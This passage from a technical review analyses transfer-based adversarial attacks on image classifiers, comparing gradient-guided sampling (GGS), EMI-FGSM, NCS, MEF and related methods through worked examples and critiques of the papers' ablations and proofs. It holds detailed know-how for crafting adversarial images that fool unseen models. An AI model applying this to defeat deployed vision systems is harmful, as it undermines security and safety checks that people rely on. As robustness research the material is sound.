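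Early gains followed by a long tail are what the square-root rule predicts. An attack moves along the sign of the gradient, so sampling error matters when it reverses a sign. Suppose the sampled gradients at each pixel value follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, or scatter, is three times or ten times its mean:

| Inner samples | Error relative to one sample | Wrong signs, scatter 3 times the mean | Wrong signs, scatter 10 times the mean |
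|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% | 46% |
| 5 | 45% | 23% | 41% |
| 15 | 26% | 10% | 35% |
| 20 | 22% | 7% | 33% |
| 50 | 14% | 1% | 24% |
| 200 | 7% | under 0.1% | 8% |

Most of the benefit comes within 15 samples when the scatter is moderate, but takes hundreds when it is large. Momentum also helps because its running total contains 200 sampled gradients by the tenth outer step, so the last row applies if the smoothed gradient has stayed the same.

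The best radius varies more between methods than the best number of samples. VMI-FGSM does best on normally trained models at 1.5ε (24 levels), PGN at 3ε (48 levels) and GRA at 3.5ε (56 levels). At 56 levels, the noise on a typical pixel value is 32 levels, twice the largest change the attack may make, so the gradients come from visibly grainy images well outside the budget. Wang and He also found a marked improvement over MI-FGSM with a very small radius of ε/5, about 3 levels.

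These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that the best radius matches the distance between models, as it did in the example with three hills. Wang and He tuned their attack on Inception-v3, as did Zhu and colleagues, with the same budget and largely the same target models. The distance between models should therefore have been similar, yet their best radii differ by more than a factor of two. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their weighting lets the attack use more distant neighbours without harm. This is plausible because the raw gradient keeps the attack tied to the loss near the current image. If so, the best radius depends as much on the update rule as on the loss surface.

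The best sampling radius also depends on the target model. VMI-FGSM's success rate peaked at a radius of 1.5ε on models without adversarial training, but was still rising at that radius on adversarially trained models. Wang and He chose 1.5ε as a compromise.

### Noise or smoothing

Niu and colleagues attribute the lower peak of random sampling to unsteady gradient directions, and they show that the loss oscillates from one inner sample to the next. But independent samples would produce this oscillation anyway, and the attack follows the average gradient, which can be steady even when individual gradients vary.

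Noise in the gradient estimate could still lower the peak. Ten steps of 1.6 levels only just reach the limit of 16, so a pixel value that moves the wrong way once ends at 12.8. Averaging more samples would fix this. Smoothing would also lower the peak, because it moves the maximum, but the attacker would need a smaller sampling radius to fix that, not more samples.

Almost every untargeted attack succeeds close to 100% of the time on the surrogate, so these success rates can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Wang and He's images fooled the surrogate every time, whatever the radius or number of samples. Targeted attacks are more informative because they often fail even on the surrogate. The table gives Niu and colleagues' results for images made on ResNet-50.

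| Attack | Sampling radius | Targeted success on the surrogate | Untargeted success on eight other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | none | 98.1% | 28.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 1.5ε | 96.6% | 48.1% |
| ANDA | random shifts | 97.6% | 60.3% |
| GRA | 3.5ε | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| PGN | 3ε | 49.5% | 73.8% |
| RAP | 1ε, searched | 26.4% | 46.1% |

VMI-FGSM and ANDA do almost as well on the surrogate as MI-FGSM, so averaging alone does not stop an attack from increasing the loss. GRA and PGN, which sample much further away, do much worse. The number of samples does not explain the difference, since VMI-FGSM, GRA and PGN all use twenty neighbours. But a wider radius both smooths the loss more and makes the sampled gradients more varied, and either effect could explain the drop.

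RAP helps separate the effect of sampling noise from the effect of seeking a high loss throughout a neighbourhood, because it draws no random samples. Even with 400 outer steps, it has the lowest targeted success on the surrogate. This objective can therefore greatly lower the loss at the adversarial example itself, even without sampling noise. The comparison is imperfect, because RAP searches for the worst neighbour, which opposes the attack much more strongly than random averaging does.

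Noise also appears to matter. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of samples past 50, the same adversarial images kept getting better at fooling adversarially trained models, though they had stopped improving against normally trained ones. The extra samples must have made the direction more accurate, so twenty samples still leave an appreciable error at GRA's wide radius. VMI-FGSM, which uses a narrower radius, shows little sign of this.

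All these experiments on sample number measured transfer, but the complaint is about how high the loss gets on the surrogate. A direct test would be to run plain random sampling at one radius with 20, 80 and 320 samples and record the surrogate's loss on the final images. Each fourfold increase in samples halves the sampling error, so if noise is the main cause, the loss should rise towards the level MI-FGSM reaches. If smoothing is the main cause, the loss should level off below that.

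## Guiding each sample by the previous gradient

Niu and colleagues attribute the low peaks of random sampling to noise. Their remedy, gradient-guided sampling (GGS), keeps the number of samples at twenty per outer step but changes where they lie. Random sampling shifts each pixel value by a random amount with a random sign, whereas GGS keeps the random amount and takes the sign from the gradient at the previous sample.

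### The sampling rule

Let $h_i$ be the gradient at inner sample i, and $p_i$ the same uniform noise as in random sampling, between −ζ and ζ for each pixel value. The rule is

$$\hat{x}_i = x_t + |p_i| \cdot \text{sign}(h_{i-1}), \qquad h_i = \nabla L(\hat{x}_i, y)$$

Take again a pixel value that starts at 120, with ζ at 32 levels. Suppose the starting sign is plus and the attack takes only four samples:

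| Inner sample | Sign of the previous gradient | Random size | Value at the sample | Gradient there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plus | 10 | 130 | −0.4 |
| 2 | minus | 25 | 95 | +0.9 |
| 3 | plus | 7 | 127 | +0.6 |
| 4 | plus | 19 | 139 | +0.2 |

The gradients add up to +1.3, so the first outer step raises the value from 120 to 121.6. The samples at 95 and 139 lie outside the budget's range of 104 to 136, which is allowed because only the adversarial image has to stay within the budget.

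GGS starts every sample from the current image $x_t$, not from the previous sample, so no sample is more than ζ away from the image. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes depth-first sampling, in which each sampled point becomes the centre for the next one. Its displacements are random, and after twenty of them the typical distance from the image is about 4.5 times that of a single displacement. If GGS moved its centre in this way, twenty displacements of 16 levels in a steady direction would move a pixel 320 levels, more than the whole range of colour values.

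### The algorithm

The full attack is MI-FGSM with the guided samples in place of the single gradient:

1. Draw a starting direction $h_0$ at random, with every entry between −ζ and ζ.
2. Set the running total g to zero, the adversarial image to the original photograph, and the step size α to ε/T.
3. For each inner sample i from 1 to N, draw new noise $p_i$, place the sample by the rule above and compute its gradient $h_i$.
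4. Add the N gradients to the running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i}{\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right\|_1}$$

5. Move the image by α along the sign of $g_{t+1}$ and clip it to the budget.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the image has taken T outer steps.

Niu and colleagues set ε to 16/255, T to 10, N to 20 and ζ to 2ε, or 32/255. The attack therefore computes 200 gradients per image. Each sample depends on the gradient before it, so an image's samples must be computed in order, whereas random samples could all be computed at once. This slows the attack little in practice, because the researchers process 64 images in parallel. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GGS processes 4.9 images per second, compared with 43.5 for MI-FGSM.

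The printed algorithm doesn't make clear what guides the first inner sample of each outer step after the first. It draws $h_0$ once, before the first outer step, and restarts the count of inner samples at every outer step. If this is taken literally, the first sample of each of the ten outer steps uses the same random signs, so ten of the 200 samples have a random direction. An implementation could instead carry over the latest gradient, so that the last sample of one outer step guides the first sample of the next and only one of the 200 has a random direction. The difference is unlikely to matter much for GGS, but it complicates the interpretation of how gradients change over the inner loop, because with carry-over the samples would have an unsteady start only in the first outer step.

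### A budget-sized step uphill

Niu and colleagues present the rule as a form of Nesterov's look-ahead, in which the attacker jumps ahead and computes the gradient there. In NI-FGSM as printed, the jump moves a typical pixel value by a few millionths of a level, whereas in GGS it moves a typical value by 16 levels, ten times the outer step that follows.

That average comes from a property of uniform noise. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 32 is the same as 16 plus a number drawn evenly between −16 and 16. With s for the signs of the previous gradient, the displacement is therefore

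$$|p_i| \cdot s = \frac{\zeta}{2} \cdot s + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}\left(-\frac{\zeta}{2}, \frac{\zeta}{2}\right)$$

At ζ = 2ε, a guided sample is an FGSM step of size ε along the previous gradient, plus random noise of radius ε. Random sampling at the same ζ adds noise of radius 2ε with no shift. The size of each pixel's displacement has the same distribution in both methods, and only the signs differ.

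The signs make a large difference to the loss. Let G be the gradient at the current image, and suppose for now that the loss is linear. A displacement along the signs of G raises the loss by $\frac{\zeta}{2}\|G\|_1$ on average, because every pixel contributes in the same direction. A random displacement raises or lowers it by about $\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{3}}\|G\|_2$, because most of the contributions cancel. If the entries of G follow a bell curve, the ratio is

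$$\frac{\frac{\zeta}{2}\|G\|_1}{\frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{3}}\|G\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \sqrt{268{,}203} \approx 360$$

The sampling radius cancels out. The ratio is smaller if the gradient is concentrated in a few places. If only 1% of the pixel values had a nonzero gradient, the ratio would be about 36.

However, GGS uses the gradient at the previous sample, which may point in quite a different direction from the gradient at the current image. For bell-shaped gradients, the rise in loss is proportional to the cosine similarity between the two. In the earlier constructed case, where two gradients have a similarity of only 0.10, a guided sample still raises the loss 36 times as much as a typical random sample changes it.

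### Where the linear estimate fails

Niu and colleagues argue that a gradient sampled close enough to the image probably points in a direction that increases the loss. But the displacement can reach 32 levels, and two results from other researchers show that the loss is far from linear at this distance.

Wang and colleagues found that a single signed step of 16 levels fooled ResNet-50 about half the time, while ten smaller steps nearly always did. If the loss were linear, no attack within the budget could beat the single step, because it would already raise the loss as much as possible. A guided sample in the first outer step is much like that single step with noise added, so it often lands where the surrogate still classifies the image correctly.

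Qiu and colleagues measured flatness within 32/255, the radius that GGS uses. Even around PGN's images, which were among the flattest, the loss changed by 2.93 on average. If the slope alone caused this change, the gradient would have a Euclidean length of about 50 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and one outer step of 1.6 levels along its signs would raise the loss by about 130, which is implausible. Most of the change must come from curvature, so random displacements change the loss much more than the linear estimate predicts. The true ratio at this radius could be far below 360, and a guided sample may overshoot a peak and end up with a lower loss than the image it started from.

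The estimate is still informative about direction. A displacement along the gradient's signs has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the gradient, compared with about 0.002 for a random displacement. All twenty random samples are therefore almost perpendicular to the direction of ascent. However many random samples an attacker takes, practically none will show how the loss changes further in that direction, where guided samples are taken.

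With guidance, the average gradient also no longer estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss, as it does in random sampling, because the displacements in GGS depend on earlier gradients and therefore on the image. If the signs s stayed fixed, the average would estimate the smoothed gradient at a point 16 levels away from the image, with noise of half the original radius. The attack then applies this direction to the image itself, although a direction that raises the loss 16 levels away is not guaranteed to raise it at the image.

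### Guidance by accumulated gradients

Niu and colleagues first considered a rule closer to Nesterov's, which they call momentum-guided sampling (MGS). It takes the signs from the sum of all the gradients so far in the inner loop:

$$\bar{x}_i = x_t + |p_i| \cdot \text{sign}(m_{i-1}), \qquad m_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} h_k$$

In GGS, each gradient guides only the next sample. GGS doesn't use a running sum of gradients because unreliable gradients from the first few samples would influence all later ones. According to the GGS paper, this "long-chain dependency" prevents the attack from exploring flat regions.

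The figures below show roughly how much this matters in the constructed case. They assume that gradients keep the same common part throughout the neighbourhood and that a linear estimate holds. The middle column gives the average distance between consecutive samples, in levels per pixel value.

| Sampling rule | Signs that change between samples | Distance between samples | Rise in loss, relative to a typical random change |
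|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 21.3 | 1 |
| Gradient-guided | 47% | 20.7 | 36 |
| Momentum-guided, after ten samples | 7% | 12.1 | 82 |

After ten samples, a new gradient barely changes the sum, so the remaining samples cluster in one corner of the neighbourhood. Samples guided by the previous gradient are spread almost as widely as random ones but still have a clear uphill bias. This combination gives a geometric meaning to the "balance" that Niu and colleagues describe, though real gradients may not closely resemble this example.

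The example also implies that sampling further uphill is not enough to make images transfer better. MGS samples further uphill than GGS by the linear estimate, yet its images transfer worse.

### The ablation

To compare the three rules, Niu and colleagues made untargeted adversarial images on ResNet-50 with each of them:

| Sampling rule | Success on the surrogate | Average success on eight other models |
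|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.74% |
| Momentum-guided | 97.5% | 58.79% |
| Gradient-guided | 99.3% | 79.93% |

Replacing random signs with those of the previous gradient cut the share of images that failed to transfer from 36% to 20%. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test of GGS on ResNet-50 with ten random seeds, the average over six models varied by only about 0.2 percentage points. The differences on the surrogate are much less informative because all three rules are close to the maximum there, and MGS beat random sampling by only two images in 1,000, assuming the usual set of photographs.

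The comparison may be somewhat unfair to random sampling. Niu and colleagues chose ζ = 2ε because it suited GGS, and they do not report tuning the radius separately for the other two rules. Random sampling might do better with a wider neighbourhood, like those GRA and PGN use. But even with those radii and additional components, neither attack exceeded 73.8% on the same eight models, so a better radius alone would probably not bring random sampling up to 79.9%.

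The result for MGS is less certain because the paper describes the rule in two ways. The sum starts with the first real gradient, $h_1$, in the formula, but with the random direction $h_0$ in the diagram. GGS uses only the signs of $h_0$, and only for a first sample, but in a sum its length also matters. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, $h_0$ has a Euclidean length of about 37.5. If the surrogate's gradients have a length of about 1, even twenty that point in exactly the same direction add up to only 20, and $h_0$ still determines nearly nine in ten of the signs. An implementation that followed the diagram would then take almost all its samples in one arbitrary direction. That could explain why MGS did worse than random sampling, even if momentum does no harm.

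The ablation covers only untargeted attacks, so it is weak evidence on whether guidance raises the surrogate's loss. Niu and colleagues provide better evidence by adding guided sampling to GRA and PGN, two attacks that otherwise sample at random. GRA's targeted success on ResNet-50, its own surrogate, rose from 67.7% to 83.2%, and PGN's rose from 49.5% to 73.3%. Untargeted transfer also improved on average for both attacks. These results fit the claim that guidance helps an attack raise the surrogate's loss, but they are less conclusive because the sampling radius of the combined attacks isn't stated. GRA and PGN normally use a larger radius than GGS, and switching to the GGS radius might by itself have made the target class easier to reach.

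### What gradient similarity can show

To explain the gains, Niu and colleagues measure how similar each sample's gradient is to the average for its outer step. They interpret the low similarity in GGS as exploration, and the high similarity in the later samples of MGS as too little exploration. The high similarity in MGS follows almost directly from its sampling rule. Once the signs settle, all the samples lie around the same shifted point, and gradients computed close together tend to agree. The measurement confirms that the samples are crowded, but doesn't show that crowding harms transfer.

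Low similarity is harder to interpret, because it can also result from overshooting. On the round hill with the loss 10 − 2d², for example, if the image is 0.2 to the left of the peak and samples are up to 1 away, a sample to the right lands beyond the peak 80% of the time. The gradient there points back to the left, so the next sample goes left, where the gradient points right again. Successive gradients often have opposite signs and so agree poorly with their average, even though the samples are all on the same hill.

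This back-and-forth can be harmless. In the example, the average gradient still points towards the peak. At the peak, the samples alternate between the two sides, so their gradients cancel more evenly than those of independent samples. On an uneven peak, however, guidance can make the attack settle at a lower loss. For the peak with slopes of 10 on the left and 2 on the right, random sampling with a radius of 1.5 settles at a loss of 8, while guided sampling with many inner samples settles at 7.6.

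The lower peak is the opposite of what Niu and colleagues report for real images. One likely reason is the number of dimensions. On a line, half of all random samples already lie uphill, so guidance adds little, but in an image, almost all random samples lie nearly perpendicular to the uphill direction. If this is why guidance works, drawings of hills in one or two dimensions cannot show the reason, and that includes the researchers' own sketch of GGS heading for the centre of a flat region.

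The rise in similarity over the inner samples of GGS is also ambiguous. Niu and colleagues infer from it that GGS favors later, steadier gradients. But the algorithm just adds up the gradients, so a later one can count for more only if it is longer or agrees better with the others, and cosine similarity to the average depends on both. Suppose all twenty gradients are at right angles to one another, so that none agree, and the last ten are twice as long as the first ten. The early gradients then have a similarity of 0.14 with the average, and the later ones 0.28. If all twenty had the same length, each would have a similarity of 0.22, because each is part of the average.

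There is good reason to expect later gradients to be longer, at least early in an attack. When the surrogate gives the true class a probability P, the loss responds to that class's score at a rate of 1 − P. This rate is 0.1 at a sample where P is still 0.9, and nearly 1 where the surrogate is completely fooled. The attack's first sample has a random direction and may leave the surrogate confident, so its gradient will often be short. If guided samples reach points where the surrogate is fooled, their gradients can be up to about ten times as long and will dominate the sum. This would support part of the researchers' account, since early unguided gradients would have little influence, but the cause would be the gradients' length rather than their stability. Plotting each gradient's length and its similarity to the average of the other nineteen would distinguish the two explanations.

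Their plots of the loss over the inner loop have a similar limitation. The curves for MGS oscillate less than those for random sampling, and those for GGS are flat and higher. The adversarial image does not move during the inner loop, so differences in loss between inner samples can only reflect where the samples lie. A rule that places samples uphill should produce a higher loss at those samples. Whether the finished image also has a higher loss depends on the outer steps, so the plots of finished images are more relevant to that question.

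### Sensitivity to the sampling radius

Niu and colleagues varied the radius ζ from 0 to 5ε, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At ζ = 0 all twenty samples coincide with the current image, so GGS is identical to MI-FGSM. Attack success on the normally trained models rises with the radius and peaks at 2ε. On the three adversarially trained models it keeps rising beyond 2ε, and above 3.5ε it declines on all eight models. They chose 2ε as a compromise between the two groups, although the attack works best on the normally trained models at that radius. They chose the radius using the same models on which they report their main results, which slightly favours GGS, but such a small adjustment can't account for a gain of 16 points over random sampling.

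GGS works best with a smaller radius than PGN or GRA, and its noise range is smaller still. At a radius of 2ε, half of the radius goes into the shift, leaving a noise range of 16 levels on either side, less than even VMI-FGSM uses. So GGS transfers well with relatively little random variation around each shifted point. At 3.5ε, the average shift is 28 levels, almost twice the total change the attack may make to a pixel.

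The test cannot show whether the shift or the noise causes the peak at 2ε, because ζ controls both. Doubling ζ doubles the uphill shift and the width of the noise. An attack with separate settings could vary one while holding the other constant, and an unequal combination might work better than the equal split that uniform noise produces.

### Controls that are missing

Compared with random sampling at the same ζ, GGS makes three changes at once. It shifts the samples uphill, halves the radius of the noise around the shifted point, and chooses a new direction for every sample. The ablation tests them only as a package. Four further attacks, each with the same number of samples and outer steps, would help to separate them:

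| Control | Shift | Noise radius | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow random sampling | none | 16 levels | Does less noise explain part of the gain? |
| Fixed uphill shift | 16 levels along the gradient at the current image | 16 levels | Does the direction have to change with every sample? |
| Shift without noise | 16 levels along the previous gradient | none | Do the random sizes matter? |
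| Borrowed gradient | 16 levels along a gradient from another photograph | 16 levels | Does the shift have to point uphill? |

The fixed uphill shift is the most important of these. It keeps GGS's displacement and noise but removes the chain from one sample to the next. If it transferred as well as GGS, the explanation based on short and long dependencies would be unnecessary. The poor result for MGS suggests that the fixed shift would transfer less well, since the signs in MGS hardly change after the first few samples. But MGS may settle on a bad direction, whereas the gradient at the current image always points uphill there.

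The borrowed gradient tests whether the spatial pattern of the samples matters. Random noise is independent from pixel to pixel, while the signs of a real gradient tend to form patches and stripes. Shifting an image along such a pattern may change the surrogate's response in ways that fine noise does not, even if the pattern is unrelated to the image. If borrowed gradients gave much of the benefit, the spatial pattern of the samples would matter more than the loss at those samples.

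Another informative control would shift the samples 16 levels along the negative of the previous gradient and leave everything else unchanged. If the attack transferred equally well, the benefit would come from sampling along the gradient's axis, in either direction. RAP and PGN give some reason to think this is possible, because both compute gradients at points downhill from where they start.

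## Sampling uphill or downhill

GGS shifts its samples uphill, towards a higher loss on the surrogate. Other attacks, such as RAP, sample downhill, towards a lower loss, and both kinds transfer better than MI-FGSM. Sampling uphill follows Nesterov's idea that a gradient taken further along the climb lets the attack correct its course early. Attacks that sample downhill keep raising the loss at the nearby point where it is lowest, which should leave the whole neighbourhood with a high loss.

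### One slope, sampled from both sides

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and let a and b be their distances from the current image, in levels. The surrogate's loss is

$$L(a, b) = 5 + 0.03a + 0.001a^2 + 0.04b - 0.002b^2$$

The loss rises more steeply as a increases, but it levels off as b increases and peaks at b = 10. The gradient at the image is (0.03, 0.04). Five levels uphill in both values, it is (0.04, 0.02), and five levels downhill, it is (0.02, 0.06). The gradient is therefore larger in a at the uphill sample and larger in b at the downhill sample.

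The same holds for real images over short distances. If g is the gradient at the image, H the Hessian and s a small shift along the signs of g, then

$$\nabla L(x + s \cdot \text{sign}(g)) \approx g + s H\, \text{sign}(g) = \nabla\left(L + s\|g\|_1\right)$$

For a downhill shift, s is negative, so to a first approximation downhill sampling penalises a steep slope, as PGN does, while uphill sampling rewards one. If flat surroundings were the main cause of transfer, uphill sampling should reduce transfer. GGS samples uphill and improves transfer, although its average shift of 16 levels is too large for the approximation to be reliable.

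The two directions also conflict less than they appear to in the formula, because an attack moves along the sign of its accumulated gradient. In the example, all three gradients are positive in both values, so each would raise both by 1.6 levels. The first step would differ only if an uphill sample lay more than 10 levels away, beyond the peak in b, or a downhill sample lay more than 15 levels away, where the slope in a reverses.

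### Enhanced momentum

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, suspected that accumulated momentum contains too much old information to be the best direction for looking ahead. Their first attack, PI-FGSM, instead looks ahead along the gradient of the previous outer step. Images made with it on Inception-v3 had a 60.2% success rate on Inception-v4, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM.

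Their second attack, EMI-FGSM, takes several samples along the same line. Let $\bar{g}_{t-1}$ be the average gradient from the previous outer step. The samples and the new average are

$$\bar{x}_i = x_t + c_i \cdot \bar{g}_{t-1}, \qquad \bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(\bar{x}_i, y)$$

The attack then adds $\bar{g}_t$ to the running total, as MI-FGSM would. The default is eleven coefficients $c_i$, evenly spaced from −7 to +7, which put five samples ahead of the image, five behind it, and one at the image itself. In the first outer step there is no earlier gradient, so all eleven samples coincide with the image. Ten outer steps require 110 gradients, and success on Inception-v4 rises to 72.7%.

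Half of EMI-FGSM's shifted samples lie behind the image, although Wang and colleagues describe the method as an extension of looking ahead. On a quadratic surface like the one in the example, the gradients ahead and behind average to exactly the gradient at the image, so the samples have no effect. Where the loss is irregular, the samples smooth it as random sampling does, but only along a single line, so small ripples in other directions still affect the gradient. How the samples are spread along the line makes little difference. Evenly spaced, uniformly random and Gaussian coefficients gave success rates between 73.0% and 74.7% on Inception-v4.

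It is unclear how far the samples lie from the image, because the formula multiplies the coefficients by the raw gradient, whose length varies. If the gradient has a Euclidean length of 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 7 moves a typical pixel value by about 3.4 levels. If each unit of the coefficient instead stood for one outer step, the same coefficient would move it by 11.2 levels.

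This uncertainty affects the two comparisons that Wang and colleagues use to defend their choice of direction. One variant samples along the accumulated momentum, and its transfer was considerably lower. But the momentum is a running total of gradients divided by the sum of their absolute values, so in the printed formula even the furthest of these samples is only about 0.06 levels from the image on average. The other variant samples at random, with noise of at most 1.6 levels, a twentieth of the radius that GGS uses. EMI-FGSM did better than this variant on normally trained models. Both comparisons may therefore reflect the samples' distance from the image as much as their direction.

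Random samples did slightly better than EMI-FGSM on adversarially trained models, even at that small radius. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy samples look more like the images those models saw in training. Qiu and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they compared EMI-FGSM with VNI-FGSM, which combines Nesterov's look-ahead with random samples. EMI-FGSM scored 82.5% to VNI-FGSM's 80.9% on Inception-v4, but only 33.5% to 44.4% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

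### How GGS differs from EMI-FGSM

Both attacks replace momentum with a more recent gradient as the guide. EMI-FGSM computes one guide per outer step and uses it for all the samples. This guide averages eleven gradients, so it is steadier than any one of them. GGS takes its guide from the previous inner sample and changes it twenty times per outer step. Its guide is noisier but more recent, and its samples spread over many directions instead of lying on one line.

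GGS also samples only on the uphill side, to the extent that its guide is accurate. It keeps only the signs of the guide and draws a separate random distance for each pixel value. EMI-FGSM keeps the relative sizes, so pixel values with large gradients move furthest.

Niu and colleagues did not include EMI-FGSM among their eight baselines, although it had replaced momentum with the latest gradient four years earlier. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much GGS gains from changing its guide within the outer step. Measuring that gain would also require further controls, because the two attacks differ in noise, distance and the side on which they sample.

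Both groups found that the latest gradient guides sampling better than accumulated gradients do. Their agreement is suggestive, but the momentum-guided version as printed in each paper has a scaling problem.

### Neighbourhood conditional sampling

The downhill approach of Qiu and colleagues starts with random neighbours $z_i$ within 32 levels of the image. Their attack, neighbourhood conditional sampling (NCS), then moves each neighbour a short distance γ to a less favourable point $z_i'$. In the objective, the attacker looks for the image that does best after these moves:

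$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\;\; \min_{\|z_i'-z_i\|_\infty \leq \gamma} \left[\, \text{mean}_i\, L(z_i') - \lambda \cdot \text{std}_i\, L(z_i') \,\right]$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the losses at the twenty samples. The objective is high when the losses are high and close together. As the attack proceeds, purely random samples tend to have similar losses. The standard deviation then does little to guide the attack, and Qiu and colleagues argue that the image gets stuck. The inner search moves the samples to worse points, which is meant to keep their losses varied.

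In practice, the standard deviation has almost no influence. Differentiating the objective gives the gradient at sample i a weight of

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 - \lambda \cdot \frac{L(z_i') - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

so samples with a low loss count for more. But λ is set to the step size divided by the number of outer steps, which is about 0.0006. A sample whose loss is two standard deviations below the mean gets only 0.13% more weight than an average one. As printed, NCS simply adds up the gradients at shifted random samples. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless report that success rose as λ approached this value and fell beyond it, which is hard to explain unless their implementation scales the term differently.

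Like NCS, its successor Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) averages over random neighbours and searches for a weak point near each one.

### Reusing old gradients

Moving a sample downhill normally requires its gradient, and the attack then needs a second gradient at the new point, as in PGN. NCS halves this cost by using gradients it has already computed. If $h_{t,i}$ is the gradient at sample i of outer step t, the first version of the rule is

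$$z_i' = z_i - \gamma \cdot \text{sign}(h_{t-1,i})$$

This moves the sample against the gradient of the sample that had the same number in the previous outer step. The move is small, with γ at 2.4 levels compared with random noise of up to 32 levels, but its effects on different pixels add up, as they do in a signed step. In the earlier constructed case, where two sampled gradients have a similarity of 0.10, the linear estimate is that the shift lowers the loss by 5.4 times as much as the random noise typically changes it.

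Samples are paired arbitrarily, since sample 7 in one outer step is unrelated to sample 7 in the next. The average gradient of the previous step would be a better guide and require no extra computation. In the constructed case, its similarity to a new sample's gradient would be 0.26. However, it would move all twenty samples in the same direction, which might defeat the aim of keeping them varied.

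### RAP and PGN as special cases

Qiu and colleagues claim to prove that RAP and PGN are special cases of NCS. For RAP, they set the number of samples to one and make γ equal to the sampling radius. With one sample the standard deviation is zero, so only the lowest nearby loss remains. But NCS searches around a random neighbour, whereas RAP searches around the adversarial image, and the proof replaces one centre with the other without justification. The reduction works if the random noise is set to zero and γ to RAP's radius, but these are not the theorem's conditions.

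For PGN, they set γ to zero, so that the samples are purely random, and assume a small sampling radius ζ. The loss is then nearly linear, and the standard deviation is proportional to the length of the gradient:

$$\text{std}\; L(z) \approx \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt{3}} \cdot \|\nabla L(x')\|_2$$

Maximising the mean loss minus a multiple of this quantity resembles PGN's objective, but the printed result has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of pixel values. The factor appears because the proof treats every random displacement as parallel to the gradient, although almost all are nearly perpendicular to it. For the usual image size, it makes the penalty 518 times too large.

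The objectives are therefore similar only in form. With NCS's settings, the corrected penalty would be about a seventieth of PGN's. PGN also samples within 48 levels and NCS within 32, and both radii are too large for a linear approximation. The proofs connect the objectives under special conditions, but they do not show that NCS includes what makes either attack work.

### Checking the signs

The version of NCS in the main experiments uses a "refined" rule, which Qiu and colleagues found to transfer better. It replaces the previous gradient with the difference between the two previous ones:

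$$z_i' = z_i - \gamma \cdot \text{sign}(h_{t-2,i} - h_{t-1,i})$$

The formula subtracts the sign of the older gradient minus the newer one. This is the same as adding the sign of the newer minus the older, so despite the minus sign, the newer gradient now pushes the sample uphill and the older one pushes it downhill.

The MEF paper prints two algorithms. The first subtracts the sign of the inner gradient, as the minimisation requires. The second, which is the final one, adds the sign of an inner gradient that consists of the newest gradient minus 0.9 times an older one:

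$$z_i' = z_i + \gamma \cdot \text{sign}(h_{\text{new}} - 0.9\, h_{\text{old}})$$

This looks like a reversal of the derivation, but it is almost the same rule as refined NCS. The table gives the direction in which each rule moves a pixel value when the newer gradient is positive:

| Older gradient | Newer gradient | Original NCS | Refined NCS | MEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +1.0 | minus | minus | minus |
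| +2.0 | +1.9 | minus | minus | plus |
| +1.0 | +2.0 | minus | plus | plus |
| −1.0 | +1.0 | minus | plus | plus |

The original NCS always moves against the newer gradient. The refined rule follows the newer gradient unless the older one has the same sign and is larger. MEF also follows it when the gradient has shrunk by less than 10%.

Refined NCS clearly contradicts its derivation in one outer step, the second. Both stored gradients start at zero, so the first step has no shift. In the second step the older gradient is still zero, so every sample moves 2.4 levels along the newer gradient, which is the exact opposite of the original rule.

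### Where each rule puts its samples

Suppose that, later in an attack on the two-pixel example, both pixel values have risen by 1.6 levels in each of the last two outer steps. To ignore noise, let the stored gradients be those at the two previous images, (0.0236, 0.0528) and then (0.0268, 0.0464). The gradient has grown in a and shrunk by 12% in b. Let the random draw for the next sample be −10 in a and +6 in b.

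For EMI-FGSM, the table shows the two outermost samples, scaled so that a coefficient of 7 moves b by 7 levels. All the NCS and MEF samples use a shift of 2.4 levels. The loss at the current image is 5.

| Rule | Change in a | Change in b | Loss at the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | −10 | +6 | 4.97 |
| GGS | +10 | +6 | 5.57 |
| EMI-FGSM, furthest ahead | +4.0 | +7.0 | 5.32 |
| EMI-FGSM, furthest behind | −4.0 | −7.0 | 4.52 |
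| Original NCS | −12.4 | +3.6 | 4.90 |
| Refined NCS | −7.6 | +3.6 | 4.95 |
| MEF | −7.6 | +3.6 | 4.95 |

GGS changes the sign of the random draw in a, and its sample lands well uphill. Original NCS moves the random sample downhill in both a and b. Refined NCS and MEF move it uphill in a, where the climb is getting steeper, and downhill in b, where the climb is levelling off. Refined NCS would move downhill as intended near the top of a hill, where the climb levels off in every direction, but uphill at the foot, where the climb gets steeper.

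In a real attack, noise largely hides this pattern. The image moves only 1.6 levels between outer steps, but two random draws at a radius of 32 levels differ by about 21 levels per pixel value on average. The difference between the stored gradients therefore mostly reflects where the two samples lie. In the constructed case, about 73% of pixel values move along the newer gradient, but the same share move against the older one. Both gradients predict the slope at the new sample equally well, so their effects cancel, and on average the refined shift leads neither uphill nor downhill. MEF's rule leads very slightly uphill, by less than half the size of a typical random change in loss.

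### Whether the theory describes the method

Qiu and colleagues defend the refined rule with a measurement. They recorded gradients from an attack on Inception-v3 and compared two estimates with the gradient the attack computed next. The first estimate was the previous gradient, and the second was the older gradient minus the newer. They report high cosine similarity for both, and higher for the second. If this is right, subtracting the second estimate does move samples downhill, and MEF's nearly identical rule probably does too.

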